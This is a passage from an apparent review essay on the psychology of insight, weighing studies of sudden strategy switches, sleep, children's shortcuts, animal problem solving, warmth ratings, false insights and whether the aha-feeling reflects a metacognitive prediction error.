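Those 18 may have improved in some other way. A person who used colour on a few trials at first and then relied on it more and more would have a shallow curve, as would a person who was already good at the hardest trials and had little room to improve. The strict criterion, a slope steeper than that of any control participant, excludes most chance fluctuations but also misses some people who discovered the rule. Some of the 18 may also have said yes because the question itself mentioned colour.

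The ten people who switched but did not report using colour may have changed strategy without noticing. A few of them probably did not change strategy at all. If people who learn nothing about colour vary in the same way as the controls, each has about a 1 in 21 chance of a steeper slope than all 20 controls. That would produce about two false switchers among the 42 people who did not report using colour. The rest of the ten probably did use it. In the eighth block, the 42 still got 69% of the hardest trials right, compared with about 60% for the whole sample before colour became useful. They would average 69% if the 32 non-switchers had stayed at 62% and the ten switchers had reached 90%, although other mixtures would also fit.

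For the 39 people who both switched and reported the rule, the questions came too late to establish whether they noticed it before or after switching. The average switch came 130 trials into a stretch of 400, which left about 270 trials, or some twelve minutes, before anyone asked. A participant could have started using colour without realising it, noticed five minutes later, and then truthfully reported the rule. Participants estimated how long they had taken to notice it, but such estimates are too rough to order two events that may have been seconds apart.

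Löwe and colleagues did not ask participants about the aha-experience, such as whether the rule had come to mind suddenly or whether they had felt surprised, certain or pleased. The 39 people had changed their behaviour abruptly and had explicit knowledge of the rule, but nobody knows how many of them had an aha, although the article's abstract says the switch "reflects an aha-moment". The researchers also did not ask whether participants had noticed their own improvement. A person can know that orange goes with X without reflecting that she used to do the task differently.

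Whether people reported using colour also seems to depend more on how well they ended up doing than on how suddenly they improved. The correlation between sudden switching and reported colour use, calculated from the table, is 0.44. Earlier studies used a simpler criterion, 75% correct on the hard trials, which ignores suddenness. In the same 99 people, that criterion correlated with reported colour use at 0.67.

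How many people count as having noticed also depends on how researchers ask. Schuck, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Spontaneous discovery of novel task solutions in children*, gave a similar task to children aged eight to ten and to young adults. Participants had to say which corner of a frame a patch of squares was closest to, and from the second block on, the patch's colour always matched the correct key. On some trials the patch sat exactly in the middle, so only colour could guide the choice. Four ways of measuring discovery gave these results:

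| | 47 children | 39 adults |
|---|---|---|
| Used colour, judging by their choices | 28% | 28% |
| Said they had discovered the rule | 43% | 39% |
| Said they had used the rule | 41% | 24% |
| Named the correct pairing of colours and corners | 61% | 63% |

The last measure gives the highest figures partly because, with two colours and two pairs of corners, someone with no idea of the rule could guess correctly half the time. The two middle rows differ because at least 15% of the adults said they had discovered the rule but did not say they had used it.

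### People who notice a rule and do not use it

Gaschler, Schuck and colleagues (2019), in *Incidental covariation learning leading to strategy change*, explain this gap by dividing strategy change into two stages. First, practice teaches people, without any effort, that two features go together. They then decide whether to act on what they have learned. In a rival theory from the psychologist Gordon Logan, each practised item builds up its own memory traces until recalling the answer becomes faster than working it out, without any such decision.

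In the first experiment, 60 people pressed one of four keys to show which corner of a frame a patch was closest to. After two blocks, each corner had its own colour. Over about 3,000 trials, one group of 20 also saw patches placed exactly in the centre. On these ambiguous trials, the group's average rate of following colour rose smoothly from the 25% expected by chance to over 50%. Some individuals suddenly began to follow colour while others never did, but averaging hid these abrupt changes.

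When Gaschler and colleagues then interviewed this group, everyone who had consistently used colour could name all four pairings, and nobody else could. A random guess would get all four right only once in 24 tries, so this was a much harder test than a yes-or-no question. A change in behaviour therefore predicted explicit knowledge perfectly here, whereas it did so fairly well in the dots task. But only about 14 people in the group used colour, so even if one in ten people who use colour this way can't name the pairings, a sample this small could easily have included none of them.

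Near the end, the researchers broke the pairing on some trials so that colour pointed to one key and position to another. Participants followed position on 70% of these trials and colour on 24%. Some followed colour almost every time. Others, who had used colour only when position was no help, did not follow it when the two conflicted, which suggests that they could choose whether to use what they knew.

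Even when participants correctly followed position on these conflict trials, they took on average about 29 milliseconds longer than usual. Gaschler and colleagues infer that all participants had learned the pairing, including those who never used it. But an average slowing doesn't show that every participant had learned it, and the slowing was greater in people who had used colour more on the ambiguous trials.

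*Using position rather than color at the traffic light* (Gaschler, Ditsche-Klein and colleagues, 2022) provides better evidence of unreported learning. The researchers reversed the roles of the features, so that 245 adults, 43 of them with attention deficit/hyperactivity disorder, had to respond to colour and were not told that position matched it. Afterwards, 145 said they had not noticed the match, yet they made more errors when the researchers broke it than on ordinary trials. The increase was larger among those who had noticed. Gaschler and colleagues call their yes-or-no question potentially suggestive, but a suggestive question should mainly produce false claims to have noticed, not false denials. The regularity therefore probably influenced people who could not report it, although only those who had noticed it came to rely on it strongly.

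There is also good evidence that people can know a pattern without using it. Gaschler and colleagues (2019) describe an earlier brain-imaging study, led by Schuck, in which some participants could afterwards say how colour and position went together but had not used colour to respond. In their own second experiment, 50 people saw some colours more often than others. Of these, 33 could name all four pairings, but only 20 met the statistical test for using colour, so at least 13 had the knowledge without clearly using it.

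It is harder to show that these people chose not to use what they knew. The test covered all nine blocks of ambiguous trials, so anyone who worked out the pairings late would have failed it. But the experimenters had told participants to respond to position, and some may have thought that using colour would break the rules. Either way, someone who keeps doing a task the old way may know of a better one.

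### "Aha" moments after a nap

The word "aha" now also refers to the behaviour itself. In *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025) gave 90 people the dots task with a 20-minute nap in the middle. Colour became predictive 50 trials before the nap. For the nap, participants rested in a dark room, each holding a plastic cup that would probably drop and wake them when they entered deeper sleep.

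The researchers left out 15 people who had found the rule before the nap and seven whose brain recordings were too poor to use. They sorted the other 68 by the deepest sleep stage each person had reached. N1 is the light sleep of nodding off, and N2 is the next, deeper stage.

| Deepest stage reached | "Insight" after the nap |
|---|---|
| Awake throughout | 10 of 18 (56%) |
| N1 | 14 of 22 (64%) |
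| N2 | 24 of 28 (86%) |

The only statistically significant difference between any two groups was between N2 and staying awake (p = 0.038). Löwe and colleagues had predicted a different pattern. In an earlier nap study by Lacaux and colleagues, 83% of people discovered the hidden rule in a number task after N1 sleep, 30% after staying awake and 14% after N2. The researchers also could not assign people to sleep stages at random, so those who reached N2 may have differed from the rest in other ways.

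The experimenters measured "aha" by behaviour. According to their methods section, a participant had an insight if she answered more than 85% of the noisiest trials correctly in the last block before they revealed the rule. They also asked participants whether they had noticed the rule and which colour went with which direction, but did not use the answers to classify anyone. The study therefore shows that people who reached N2 were more likely to end up using colour, but not whether they were more likely to have an aha-experience.

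This criterion does not require a sudden change, although most of the changes were sudden. Accuracy rose by an average of 25 percentage points within 15 trials of the switch. The difference in criteria matters more when Löwe and colleagues compare the 71% of nappers who had an "insight" with the 49 of 99 people who did in their earlier experiment, which had no nap. The earlier figure counted only people with unusually steep slopes, and some of the other 50 may well have reached 85% more slowly. Part of the apparent benefit of resting could therefore come from the change of criterion. The comparison between sleep stages does not have this problem, because all three groups were judged by the same criterion.

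### Children who used a shortcut before they could describe it

To find out whether people notice a switch when it happens, researchers have to ask them on every trial. Siegler and Stern (1998), in *Conscious and unconscious strategy discoveries*, did this with second graders solving problems such as 18 + 5 − 5. A child can add 5 and then subtract it, or see that the answer must be 18. Siegler (2006), in *From Unconscious to Conscious Insights*, describes the design in detail.

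The study ran for eight weekly sessions with 39 German children. Eight already used the shortcut in the first session, and the researchers randomly assigned the other 31 to two groups. In four of the later sessions, one group received only problems that the shortcut could solve, while the other received an equal mix of these and problems that it couldn't, such as 18 + 5 − 7. After each problem, the child explained how she had solved it, and the researchers compared her explanation with her solution time and a video recording.

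Siegler and Stern classified a child's answer as ordinary computation if she took eight seconds or more and visibly calculated. They classified it as the shortcut if she answered within four seconds, showed no sign of calculating, and said she had not calculated. If she answered equally fast but said she had added and subtracted, they classified it as an unconscious shortcut.

Almost 90% of the children used the shortcut unconsciously before they first reported it. Average solution time fell abruptly, from 12 seconds on the three problems before a child's first unconscious use of the shortcut to under three seconds on the problem where it was first used. Unconscious use was most common just before the first report. In the group that received only shortcut problems, children used the shortcut unconsciously on 80% of the last three problems before they first described it, compared with 9% of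 problems in the experiment as a whole.

Most of these children could not yet explain the shortcut when their solution times suddenly dropped, although they could a few problems later, so the drop alone did not show that a child could explain it. If Siegler and Stern had waited until the end of the study to ask, almost every child would have both switched to the shortcut and reported it, like the 39 people in the dots task. A final questionnaire cannot detect a short period in which someone uses a strategy but cannot yet report it.

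It is less certain that the children were unaware of the shortcut during this period. They soon described it, so they did not lack the words. But they may have thought calculating was the proper way to do arithmetic and said what they believed an adult wanted to hear. They may also have noticed the shortcut so briefly that they had forgotten it by the time they answered.

SCADS*, a computer model that Siegler developed with Roberto Araya, offers another possible explanation for why reports come late. In the model, a learner can describe a strategy only when its activation passes a threshold. Activation is the number of times the strategy has been used multiplied by the average time it takes, so a three-second shortcut used twice scores 6, while a 12-second calculation used once scores 12. A new and fast strategy is therefore the hardest to describe. But learners could be aware of a strategy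 before it passes this threshold.

The model has only two basic strategies, computation and the shortcut. The unconscious shortcut arises when the shortcut interrupts a calculation that has just begun. If children work the same way, a child who said "I added" in the early reports may have been correctly describing how she started.

Siegler and Stern's question was also about method, and people can notice a solution without knowing how they reached it. *Dissociable Effects of Verbalization on Solving Insight and Non-Insight Problems* reviews experiments in which asking people to put their thoughts into words made them worse at insight problems but not at other problems. The researchers who ran them concluded that people cannot report the steps that produce an insight. If so, a failure to describe those steps is weak evidence that the person was unaware of the result. Siegler and Stern's findings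 strongly support the claim that a switch can come before explicit knowledge, but give weaker support to the claim that it can come before any awareness.

### Apes, pigeons and rats

Animals cannot explain their solutions, even afterwards, so researchers who credit them with insight have to infer it from behaviour, as Köhler did with his chimpanzee Sultan. But Köhler's chimpanzees were born in the wild, and he did not know what they had learned before they came to him. An observer who has not seen an animal practise can mistake a smooth, practised solution for a discovery.

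In 1984, Robert Epstein and colleagues ran an experiment with pigeons whose training they controlled. They taught the birds to push a small box towards a spot on the floor and, separately, to climb onto a box and peck a toy banana hanging overhead. The birds also learned that jumping and flying at the banana got them nothing. The experimenters then hung the banana out of reach and put the box elsewhere in the chamber, a new situation for the birds. At first the pigeons looked back and forth between the banana and the box. Then they pushed the box towards the banana, stopped when it was underneath, climbed up and pecked. Birds that had not learned to push the box towards a target did not solve the problem.

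The pigeons' behaviour closely resembled Sultan's, including the pause, and Epstein's team could say where each part of it came from. Their result shows that an animal's sudden solution need not come from a special faculty of insight, roughly as the dots network shows for strategy switches. It does not show that Sultan solved his problem in the same way, or that the pigeons noticed nothing, because knowing how an animal acquired the parts of a solution does not tell us what it was aware of when it combined them.

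Durstewitz and colleagues (2010) recorded groups of neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex, an area at the front of the brain, while rats gave up a familiar rule and worked out a new one. The neurons' activity often jumped from one pattern to another instead of shifting gradually, and the jumps came close in time to the improvements in performance. The researchers suggested that moments of sudden insight might accompany this kind of learning.

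The rats' recorded brain activity changed abruptly too, so the abrupt change in behaviour is less likely to be an artefact of scoring answers as right or wrong. The recordings are weaker evidence that the rats noticed anything, because any lasting change in behaviour involves some change in the brain, whether or not the animal is aware of it. The dots network also changes quickly inside when its behaviour switches, as its colour gate opens. Before treating the rats' neural jumps as a sign of noticing, researchers would need to show that such jumps occur in people when they notice a rule but not when they start using it without noticing.

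### What could separate insight from a change of strategy

**Transfer** to new cases may show that a learner has noticed a rule, because someone who has grasped it should be able to apply it beyond the examples that taught it. In their second experiment, Gaschler and colleagues showed some colours three times as often as others. The 20 people who came to use colour started at about the same point for both, around trial 403 for frequent colours and 449 for rare ones, although by then they had seen a frequent pairing about 151 times and a rare one only 57 times. If they had learned each colour separately, as Logan's theory of item-by-item learning predicts, they should have started using the rare colours much later. The result instead favours a general decision to use colour.

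However, transfer does not always require understanding. Because the dots network receives colour as a single number, anything it learns from orange dots changes its response to purple dots by the same amount. In Siegler and Stern's study, the children who had practised only shortcut problems transferred the shortcut more often, but they also transferred it to problems such as 18 + 5 + 5, where it gives the wrong answer.

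A broader kind of transfer is harder to explain in this way. Gaschler and colleagues describe earlier work in which people who had been able to discover a shortcut in one task were more likely to find a different shortcut in the next, although the tasks shared no stimuli or responses. They seem to have learned that a task may contain a shortcut. The dots network has nowhere to store that knowledge, so this kind of transfer would at least distinguish it from human learners.

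Reportability is the best available test of explicit knowledge, particularly when researchers ask soon after the switch and require the person to state the rule. But it does not identify insight. A participant who starts using colour because the experimenter has just explained the rule will switch abruptly and report the rule perfectly without having discovered it. Requiring insight to be reportable would also exclude all animals by definition, including the chimpanzee Sultan.

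Restructuring comes closest to what the Gestalt psychologists meant by insight, but researchers need to detect it separately from the improvement it is supposed to explain. Conflict trials and brain recordings each offer a way to do this. In the conflict trials of the 2019 experiments, people who followed colour even when it disagreed with position seem to have replaced the original task, while those who used colour only when position was no help seem to have added to it. In Schuck's imaging study, information about colour appeared in the medial prefrontal cortex shortly before participants began to use it, while information about position weakened there.

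Both methods can show that a person represents the task differently, but not that she is aware of the difference. The imaging result suggests that the representation can change before behaviour does. If the dots network's switch from motion to colour counts as restructuring, then restructuring can happen in a system that doesn't notice anything.

The **feeling** is the only one of the four that would directly separate an aha-experience from a mere change of strategy. It may be of little use for deciding whether someone has understood a rule, since people also report ahas with wrong solutions. Researchers cannot infer it from a learning curve or a correct description of the rule, so they have to ask about it separately, and soon enough after the switch that people describe what they felt rather than reconstruct it from what they now know.

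## What the aha-experience consists of

Researchers usually measure the aha-experience by asking people, after each solution, whether they had one or how strong it was. They often describe the experience beforehand, which can shape the answers. In *It's a kind of magic*, Danek, Fraps and colleagues told participants that an aha is sudden and obvious, like a light bulb coming on, and leaves them fairly confident without having to check. When participants later described their ahas in their own words, 51 of the 170 points they made repeated these instructions.

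Other researchers tell participants less about what an aha is. Hedne, Norman and Metcalfe (2016), in *Intuitive Feelings of Warmth and Confidence in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, told participants only that the solution appears "out of nowhere" and that they cannot explain all the reasoning behind it. Wiley and Miller (2026), in *Aha! Ratings as Metacognitive Judgments*, gave their 377 participants no definition. Chandolia, Kidd and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Aha! Moments in Problem Solving and Generative Ideation*, asked first whether an aha occurred and then how strong it was, because having no aha may differ in kind from having a weak one. When studies disagree about how common ahas are, part of the reason may be that they asked participants different questions.

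### Warmth before the solution

People can also report how near they feel to a solution while they are working on it. Psychologists call this feeling warmth, as in the children's game. Metcalfe and Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in insight and noninsight problem solving*, used it to test whether some solutions arrive without warning. Their participants worked on five puzzles that earlier researchers had classed as insight problems and five that need several steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves discs between pegs. In one insight problem, water lilies double in area every day and cover a lake on day 60, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it. Every 15 seconds, participants marked their warmth on a line running from cold to hot.

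Metcalfe and Wiebe measured how far warmth had risen by the last mark before the answer. For each person, they compared every solved insight problem with every solved multistep problem, leaving out ties. Their statistic, gamma, is the share of these pairs in which warmth rose more for the multistep problem, minus the share in which it rose more for the insight problem. Gamma averaged 0.23, or 0.26 when they took solving time into account. A gamma of 0.26 means the multistep problem had the larger rise in about 63% of pairs. They call both figures significant, but only 19 people gave usable data, and both figures fall slightly short of the usual threshold (p is about 0.06 for each, and for the lower figure that is with a one-sided test).

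Their second experiment, which replaced the multistep puzzles with school algebra, gives firmer evidence. Thirty-nine students gave usable warmth ratings. Gamma was 0.35 and 0.32 on the two measures, so warmth rose more before the algebra solution than before the insight solution in about two thirds of pairs. The students' advance rankings of which problems they were most likely to solve predicted success in algebra (gamma 0.40) but not on the insight problems (0.08). A ranking based on how many students solved each insight problem predicted individual success very well (0.77), so those problems did differ in difficulty. Students expected to solve 59% of the insight problems but solved 34%, and they expected to solve 73% of the algebra problems but solved 55%.

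Metcalfe and Wiebe proposed defining insight by this pattern, in which warmth ratings stay flat and then jump, but they did not ask participants whether they had an aha. Algebra also differs from riddles in that someone who knows the procedure can count the remaining steps. A better test compares solutions with and without an aha on the same kind of problem. Two later studies did this, and their results disagree.

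Hedne and colleagues showed 51 students 15-second clips of magic tricks and asked how each trick worked. Of the 971 proposed solutions, 29% came with an aha. Warmth, the students' rating of how close they felt to a solution, rose by an average of 2.9 points on a 100-point scale before these solutions and 0.3 points before the others. The difference was not reliable. But if warmth hardly rises before ordinary solutions either, there is no gradual rise to contrast with a sudden jump. The analysis also excluded most trials because they had too few warmth ratings, which left only 50 solutions with an aha.

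Kizilirmak, Serger and colleagues (2018), in *Feelings-of-Warmth Increase More Abruptly for Verbal Riddles*, used puzzles in which the solver looks for a word that combines with three others, such as "horse" for "power", "shoe" and "radish". The 36 participants rated warmth from 0 to 4 every five or six seconds. Warmth rose by 2.6 points over the last three ratings before a solution if it came with an aha, and by 1.4 points if it did not.

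This result supports the idea of a jump in warmth, but the jump came earlier than in the 1987 experiments. In those experiments, warmth rose less before insight solutions because it jumped only when the answer arrived. In the word puzzles, it had already jumped by the last rating before participants announced an answer. Some participants may have felt the answer coming a few seconds ahead. Others may already have had it but not yet pressed the key, a possibility that led Hedne and colleagues to discard the last rating. Ratings five seconds apart are too coarse to distinguish these cases.

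Even a perfectly measured jump would show only that the solver had not seen the solution coming, not what she felt when it came.

### Pleasure, relief, certainty, surprise and suddenness

In *It's a kind of magic*, 50 students watched up to three showings of each of 34 magic tricks, and 41% of the solutions they proposed came with an aha. At the end, they rated their ahas as a whole on five scales from 0 to 100. Pleasure scored highest, at 88.5, and having been stuck beforehand scored lowest, at 60.9, with suddenness, surprise and certainty in between. Two weeks later, the students gave similar ratings from memory.

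Pleasure also dominated the free descriptions. In the first session, 24 students mentioned emotions but no change in how they saw the trick, while only five mentioned such a change but no emotions. But the students did not rate solutions they reached without an aha, so some of the pleasure may have come simply from solving a trick. *What about False Insights* includes that comparison and found that pleasure, suddenness and certainty each rose with the strength of the aha, among both right and wrong solutions.

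Relief emerged as a component from the free descriptions, where students mentioned it 19 times over the two sessions, and was not one of the original five scales. In *What about False Insights*, it was the only component associated specifically with ahas for correct solutions. Relief requires earlier tension, so participants in the dots task, who already had a method that worked, may have felt little relief even if they had ahas.

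Certainty does not appear in the reports merely because experimenters suggest it. Hedne and colleagues left confidence out of their definition, and participants were still more confident in solutions that came with an aha:

| Average confidence (scale of 1 to 100) | With an aha | Without an aha |
|---|---|---|
| Right solutions | 81 | 74 |
| Wrong solutions | 74 | 66 |

People were as confident in their wrong solutions with an aha as in their right solutions without one.

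Yet people can be certain of what they have recognised without feeling a strong aha. Ishikawa, Toshima and Mogi (2019), in *How and When?*, showed ten adults pictures of objects reduced to black and white blotches, which gradually turned back into greyscale photographs. Participants pressed a key when they recognised the object, then rated their experience on scales from 1 to 6. A drum, which they recognised almost at once, scored an average of 5.7 for confidence but only 2.8 for aha. A picture of pencils, which most of them recognised only when it was nearly complete, scored 5.5 for confidence and 4.9 for aha. Pictures that took longer to recognise tended to get higher aha ratings, but only when confidence was high.

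People also report ahas without being certain. Confidence ratings for wrong solutions with an aha averaged 74, with a standard deviation of 23 points. Since the scale stops at 100, ratings can be that spread out only if some lie near the middle of the scale or below. Strong certainty is therefore typical of what people call an aha but not essential to it, at least when the experimenter's definition does not mention certainty.

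Surprise is less closely tied to the aha-experience than people often assume. In *What about False Insights*, surprise predicted aha-experiences only for wrong solutions. A solver can be surprised only if she expected something else, perhaps about her own progress, and one theory holds that the whole aha-experience is an error in predicting that progress.

Pleasure and relief are feelings, and certainty is a metacognitive feeling. Suddenness is harder to classify. Solvers in the magic-trick study rated whether the solution had come slowly or quickly, which is a judgement about the past and can be mistaken. They can also be mistaken about having been stuck. Suddenness may also be felt as the answer arrives, but a rating of speed does not distinguish that experience from a belief about what happened.

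Some evidence suggests that felt suddenness has its own source. *Between automatic and control processes* (2022) found that the relationships between the elements of a word puzzle predicted how sudden the solution felt, even after adjusting for whether it was correct. They did not predict the overall aha rating in the same way. These analyses were exploratory, but they suggest that suddenness and the positive emotion may come from different processes, which an overall aha rating combines.

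### Sudden performance and felt suddenness

An observer can see from a learning curve that performance changed suddenly. Felt suddenness is the learner's own impression that the answer came suddenly, and either can occur without the other. A commuter might suspect for weeks that a lane is quicker than her usual route, grow steadily surer, and then switch overnight without anything having felt sudden. Or she might realise in a flash why she is always late, but take months to become punctual.

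To an observer, every solution to a puzzle is abrupt, because the solver has no answer one moment and has one the next. If that were enough for the feeling of insight, every solution would bring an aha. But in *It's a kind of magic*, 59% of solutions came without one, as did 24% of the correct solutions that Kizilirmak and colleagues' participants found themselves. Someone who thinks a sudden change is enough could reply that scoring answers only as right or wrong hides gradual progress, and that a sudden change in the solver's thinking brings the feeling. For the Gestalt psychologists, that change was restructuring.

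### Restructuring and the feeling

Sandkühler and Bhattacharya (2008), in *Deconstructing Insight*, recorded electrical activity from the scalps (EEG) of 21 people as they solved word puzzles like the one with "horse". After each solution, participants rated from 0 to 3 how suddenly it had come and how far they had restructured the problem. Among correct solutions without a hint, the average correlation between the two ratings was −0.39, although they should rise together if restructuring causes the feeling of suddenness. Participants rated suddenness high and restructuring low for 55.6% of these solutions, and rated both high for 23.3%.

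Sandkühler and Bhattacharya compare the 55.6% with a chance level of 25%, but that level is correct only if participants used the upper and lower halves of each scale equally often. Participants rated 79% of solutions as sudden, so the figure could be high even if the two ratings were unrelated. The negative correlation is better evidence that one rating can be high when the other is low.

The researchers offer two explanations, which they consider compatible. First, some answers may have come to mind so quickly that there was nothing to restructure, and participants called them sudden because they were fast. The solution times fit this explanation, since solutions that took longer got higher restructuring ratings and lower suddenness ratings. Second, people may restructure without being aware of it. Someone who monitors her own thinking poorly would notice only the answer, which would seem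 to come from nowhere. On this view, a strong feeling of suddenness goes with little metacognition, though it could still depend on some.

Sandkühler and Bhattacharya support the idea of unnoticed restructuring with results from participants who received a hint. The hint implied that they needed a new approach, and they rated restructuring as high for 84.3% of the correct solutions that followed. The correlation with suddenness shrank to −0.08. But a hint may change what people report as well as what they notice, since someone who has just learned that her approach was wrong has an obvious reason to say she changed it.

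In the recordings, sudden solutions followed stronger fast (gamma) activity towards the back of the head, while solutions with full restructuring followed weaker, slower (alpha) activity over the right front. This difference would suggest that separate processes are involved, but the restructuring result did not reach the usual threshold for statistical significance, so the evidence is inconclusive.

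A low restructuring rating may mean that the solver restructured nothing or that she did not notice doing so. Danek, Williams and Wiley avoided this ambiguity in a 2020 study, which Kizilirmak and colleagues describe. Participants watched magic tricks and repeatedly rated how relevant various verbs were to how each trick worked. A shift from irrelevant verbs to relevant ones shows that a person has begun to see the trick differently, whether or not she would say so. The shift was more sudden for tricks solved with an aha than for the others.

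Together, the two studies suggest that an aha often accompanies a sudden change of representation that the solver cannot describe as such. But the evidence for this link is mixed. Wiley and Miller cite another study that used relevance ratings and found no relation with ahas, and an eye-movement study that found one.

Their own experiment counts against a link between restructuring and the aha feeling. They used four puzzles that usually tempt people into a wrong start. In one, ten coins form a triangle, and the solver has to move three of them so that the triangle points the other way. Participants wrote down the first move they thought of, then had three minutes to solve the puzzle and rated their aha from 1 to 5. If restructuring produces the feeling, ratings should have been highest among people who began wrongly and still found the solution, but they were highest among people whose first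 move was correct. On the two matchstick-equation puzzles, people who recovered from a wrong start gave ratings no higher than people who never found the solution.

Few people recovered from a wrong start on the other two puzzles (12 on the triangle and 20 on the other), so those ratings are imprecise. Wiley and Miller also acknowledge that someone may have restructured the problem before writing anything down. Still, their result fits a simpler account, in which people infer that they had an aha from cues such as how easily the answer came and how pleased they are with it. Wiley and Miller compare aha ratings to a student's judgement of how well she has learned a text, which also rests on cues and is often wrong.

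However, people may infer their aha ratings even if the feeling itself involves no inference. The finding shows most directly that these ratings are a poor measure of restructuring.

### False insights and borrowed conviction

Correct answers bring ahas more often than wrong ones, but the size of the difference depends on the task. In Hedne and colleagues' study of magic tricks, 57% of solutions with an aha were right, compared with 37% of the others. An aha came with 39% of right solutions and 22% of wrong ones, so it multiplied the odds that a solution was right by only about 1.8. In the hidden-figure study, Ishikawa and colleagues found that 98% of answers with a strong aha were right, but so were 90% of the rest.

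Researchers can also deliberately produce false insights, which are ahas with wrong solutions. *Insight and the selection of ideas* (Laukkonen, Webb and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment by Grimmer and colleagues in which participants read a list of related words and then tried to solve an anagram that looked as though it belonged with the list but had an unrelated solution. They had far more false insights than people who had not read such a list. According to the title of a later study by Grimmer's group, cited in *The Adaptive Function of Insight* (2024), detailed warnings reduce these false ahas but do not prevent them.

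The feeling can also affect how people judge an idea that did not cause it. In an experiment with 300 people, Laukkonen and colleagues scrambled one word in a factual statement, such as "ithlium is the lightest of all metals". Participants who unscrambled the word rated the statement as truer than those who ran out of time and were shown the answer. The difference was largest when solving the anagram brought an aha. The researchers conclude that people mistook the pleasure and conviction of solving the anagram for a sign that the statement was true.

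Prior knowledge might also explain the result, since somebody who half remembers that lithium is the lightest metal will find the anagram easier and already has a reason to believe the statement. In three further experiments with more than 4,000 people, Laukkonen and colleagues used general claims that no remembered fact could help with, such as "free will is a powerful illusion", and ahas again made people believe the claims more. People inclined to agree with a claim might still guess the missing word sooner, but the results make it likely that at least some of the conviction came from the anagram.

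### A heuristic for selecting ideas

Laukkonen and colleagues argue that the feeling of insight serves a purpose, which explains both its accuracy and its errors. Many ideas come from processing that the thinker cannot observe, so she cannot check the steps that led to them. The researchers propose that the feeling signals how well a new idea fits her situation and what she already knows. It draws her attention to the idea and makes her confident enough to act on it without working through the alternatives. They call this the Eureka heuristic, since a heuristic is a quick rule that works well on average but can fail.

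The proposal predicts that the feeling is usually right. In one set of experiments with word and picture puzzles, 92% of solutions with an aha were correct. In another experiment, participants squeezed a grip sensor when they had an aha. They unintentionally squeezed harder during stronger ahas, and the strength of the squeeze predicted whether the answer was right. But such puzzles tend to have one answer that is easy to recognise once found, whereas a wrong explanation of a magic trick can also fit everything the viewer saw. This may be why ahas were much less reliable in the study by Hedne and colleagues.

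The accuracy of aha solutions does not show that the feeling reflects how well an idea fits. *How Difficult Was It?* gives three other possible reasons why ahas go with correct answers. The mind may reach these solutions in a single step, restructuring may produce better solutions, or the feeling may come from the problem suddenly becoming easier to process. Only one of these reasons requires restructuring. A sudden increase in ease could also explain the false insights, because related words can make a wrong answer come easily.

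Accuracy also doesn't show that people use the feeling to choose between ideas. The anagram experiments are better evidence, because in them the feeling changed what people believed. Hedne and colleagues found something similar when they asked participants, after each proposed solution, to choose between four explanations of the trick. Participants whose own solution was wrong picked the explanation closest to it in 63% of cases if they had had an aha, and in 51% if they had not. The feeling may have made them keep their idea, or the idea may have seemed better to them from the start.

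If the aha feeling helps people select ideas, it should also occur in tasks that have more than one solution. Chandolia and colleagues compared word puzzles with a listing task, in which 64 students named as many fruits, countries or things that make noise as they could. The ahas students reported while listing were as strong as those they reported for the puzzles. Later answers in a list came more slowly, were more novel and were more often accompanied by an aha.

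This comparison covers only the strength of ahas that occurred, and 64 people are too few to rule out a small difference. Chandolia and colleagues do not regard the lists as evidence against restructuring either. They suggest that people use up the obvious answers, get stuck, and then have to think of the category in a new way. Someone who runs out of kitchen noises might turn to the weather. But an answer such as "thunder" could also simply come to mind after a longer search, and the timing would look the same.

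### What this means for sufficiency

Aha-experiences follow correct restructuring often enough to be useful to the person who has them, but either can occur without the other. The feeling therefore involves more than restructuring. It also involves more than a sudden change in behaviour, because such a change can go unnoticed.

A sudden change in behaviour might still cause the feeling of insight if it made a task abruptly easier and the person noticed the difference, since several of these results suggest that a sudden gain in ease triggers the feeling. None of these experiments tested this, because they all concerned answers, ideas or pictures, and none changed how well people performed a task without also changing what they understood.

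The experiments are also badly suited to finding an aha without metacognition, because participants have to reflect on their own thinking to say whether a solution felt sudden or how strong an aha was.

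## Whether the feeling is an error in predicting one's own progress

People often describe an aha as surprising, and it is hard to see how someone could be surprised by her own success without having some expectation about it. This leads to an argument that the aha-experience requires metacognition:

1. An aha includes surprise at one's own success.
2. Surprise requires a violated expectation.
3. The violated expectation concerns one's own problem solving.
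4. Representing one's own problem solving is metacognition.

If all four premises are true, a learner without metacognition cannot have an aha, however abruptly its behaviour changes. But this follows only if every aha includes surprise, because an aha without surprise could occur without metacognition.

### Solving a problem sooner than expected

Dubey, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Aha! moments correspond to metacognitive prediction errors*, identify the expectation as a forecast of solving time. They propose that a person working on a problem also maintains a model of her own ability to solve it and predicts how long she will take. If she finishes much sooner than she predicted, she has an aha and learns that she is more competent than she had realised. The error in her forecast is

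metacognitive prediction error = predicted solution time − actual solution time

Dubey and colleagues liken a positive error to a reward prediction error, a central quantity in theories of learning from reward. A reward strengthens the behaviour that led to it unless it was fully expected. If an unexpectedly quick solution works like an unexpected reward, that would explain why aha moments feel good.

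On this theory, a sudden change in behaviour brings an aha only if the solution comes sooner than the person expected. Suppose Ana and Ben each solve the same anagram in 40 seconds. When they first see it, Ana expects to need two minutes and Ben expects to need 30 seconds. Ana should have a strong aha because she finishes 80 seconds sooner than she expected, and Ben should have none because he finishes 10 seconds later than he expected. An observer who sees only their behaviour would find no difference and could not know whether either finished sooner than expected.

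The theory does not fit the classic case of insight, in which the solver gets stuck, if the forecast is made only at the start. If Ana expects a puzzle to take one minute, but suddenly sees the answer after five minutes without progress, her error is −4 minutes and she should feel no aha. The theory can explain her aha if she keeps revising her forecast. After five minutes without progress she may expect to need another ten, so an answer that comes then is ten minutes early. This version also fits the experiments in which people felt no closer to a solution until just before they found it. But it is harder to test, because researchers would have to know what the solver expected at the last moment. Moroshkina, Pavliuchik and colleagues (2024) point out in *The Aha! experience is associated with a drop in the perceived difficulty* that it is unclear how often solvers update their predictions.

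### Separating expectation from speed

In a 2021 preprint, Dubey's team showed people anagrams for one second each and asked how long they would need to solve them, up to three minutes. Participants then solved the anagrams and rated each aha from 1 to 7. They reported stronger ahas when they solved an anagram faster than predicted by a wider margin. In the 2026 article, two large experiments with preregistered hypotheses also linked prediction errors to ahas.

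A correlation of this kind can arise even if expectations have no effect. If everyone predicted 60 seconds for every anagram, the error would vary only because the actual time varied, and its correlation with aha strength would be a correlation between speed and aha strength. Easy anagrams alone could produce that correlation, since people solve them quickly and tend to find the answers sudden, certain and pleasing. A fair test has to separate the effect of what people expected from the effect of how fast they were.

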